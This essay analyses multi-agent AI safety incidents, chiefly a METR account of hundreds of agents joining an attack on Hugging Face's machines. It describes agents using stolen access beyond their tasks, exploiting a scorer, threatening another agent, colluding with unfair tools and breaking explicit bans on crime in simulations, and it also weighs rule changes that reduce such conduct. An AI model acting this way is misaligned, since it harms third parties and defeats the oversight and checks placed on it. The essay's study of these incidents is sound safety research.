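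The "nothing to lose" argument resembles the way complicity trapped the sales manager's colleagues. Many agents had seen an answer to their task that the group had worked out improperly, and they mistakenly believed the scorer would disqualify them for having seen it. Honest work seemed pointless to them, as it might to a junior employee who has already backdated one contract. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this.

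Objections were rare and seldom changed anything. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen access. In METR's account, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but usually carried on.

Many agents followed others. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after the breakthrough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing the attack by saying that its peers were doing it. Agents also copied harmless habits. One set up a personal inbox because the main board had become too crowded, and others did the same within hours.

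### Was there an exploitative disposition?

The agents exploited Hugging Face, but they mostly treated each other generously. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing so that others could learn. METR did not notice agents free riding on the others. This is nearly the opposite of psychopathy and looks more like behavior in the die task, where people lie partly to help a partner.

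The coordinating agent is a harder case. It had others run risky experiments whose results it could use, which fits the definition of exploitation if those agents lost by it. But the results were meant for hundreds of agents, and many volunteers thought they had already failed. One volunteer, the first to propose a certain kind of experiment, cancelled its own attempt after several others had gone ahead, because the risk to its score seemed too high. A person who did this might be Machiavellian or might just have changed their mind.

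METR had the model GPT-5.6 Sol classify why 100 agents had joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, a direct assignment in 25 and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Its classifications may therefore make the group look somewhat more generous than it was.

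### Why ordinary agents might do this

Shared training probably explains much of why the agents joined so quickly. About 95 per cent of them ran on one internal OpenAI model, so the attack was more like one person deciding 700 times to break the law than 700 people each deciding separately. One researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. That could explain both their generosity and their readiness to take orders from strangers, but METR did not investigate whether it did.

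Task pressure may also explain several of the cases. The agents in the attack often had impossible tasks, the agents in the queue couldn't finish without jumping ahead, and Grok often threatened Atlas's existence in a version that gave it no easy way to report failure. But pressure doesn't affect every model in the same way. The Claude agents needed energy as much as the Gemini agents did, but they committed no crimes in their own town.

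Conformity is harder to separate from good sense. When hundreds of agents switch to a plan after a breakthrough, they may be following the crowd or responding to news that the plan now works. The same ambiguity arises when people watch others steal without being fined. METR classified far more agents as seeking information about the scorer than as trying to help their peers, which suggests that most had their own reasons, though the agent that cited its peers as a justification had a weaker excuse.

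*Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins* explains such behavior as imitation of workplace text. The message board offers some indirect support, since agents there used owners, deadlines, holds and vetoes much as people do in a software company. But these are cooperative habits that have little to do with coercion. All the models have presumably learned from a lot of writing about offices, so that writing alone can't explain why some developers' models threatened Atlas and others did not.

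So the claim that situations are enough needs a qualification. When the situation stayed the same but the model changed, the number of crimes in the towns went from zero to 683. The medical agents' error rate went from zero to 100 per cent when their roles and case stayed the same but the way they heard about the doctor changed. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that a list of group failures cannot establish which rules, information or mixtures of agents are sufficient to cause them. To establish that, researchers need to change one thing at a time, and only some of these studies did.

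### Changing the rules

Removing the description of the doctor as highly experienced had the clearest effect of any change tested. The agents also lose little by it, since they can judge a recommendation without knowing how senior its source is. A group would lose useful information if the expert were usually right, but Huang and colleagues tested only an expert who was wrong.

Charging for favours had more mixed results. When moving another agent up the queue cost $80, the alliance between the first and third agents broke down early, and Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolies. But they counted a run as a monopoly only if some of the agents had used up all the cheap hours. In the typical run with the fee, the first agent finished its job and the third completed only its first stage. That left four cheap hours, too few for the second agent's first stage, and the second agent couldn't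 afford the higher price. This run didn't count as a monopoly, although only one agent finished its job, compared with two without the fee.

Fairer rewards may help when the problem is that everyone leaves the unpleasant work to others. In another of Huang's simulations, three agents had five rounds to divide up three steps of a project. When every step took four units of time but one paid 5 points and the other two paid 1 point each, all three runs failed. The agents left low-paid work unclaimed even though they knew this would make the project fail for everyone.

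The wording of a prompt can also affect whether agents exploit others. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, an agent that refused a tool described as unfair might still accept the same tool when nobody mentioned the unfairness. An ethical prompt also stopped the coercion in *Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins*. Both results suggest instructions can help, but a company can't label every unfair opportunity in advance. Agents may also ignore instructions, as the Grok and Gemini agents in the simulated towns did when they broke explicit bans on crime hundreds of times.

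The agents on the message board made some rules of their own, which METR observed but did not test. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the others for consent or a veto. The others objected on ethical grounds, which stopped the plan. In another case, an agent announced that it would take a risky action unless somebody vetoed it. It gave the others about 40 seconds, nobody replied, and it went ahead.
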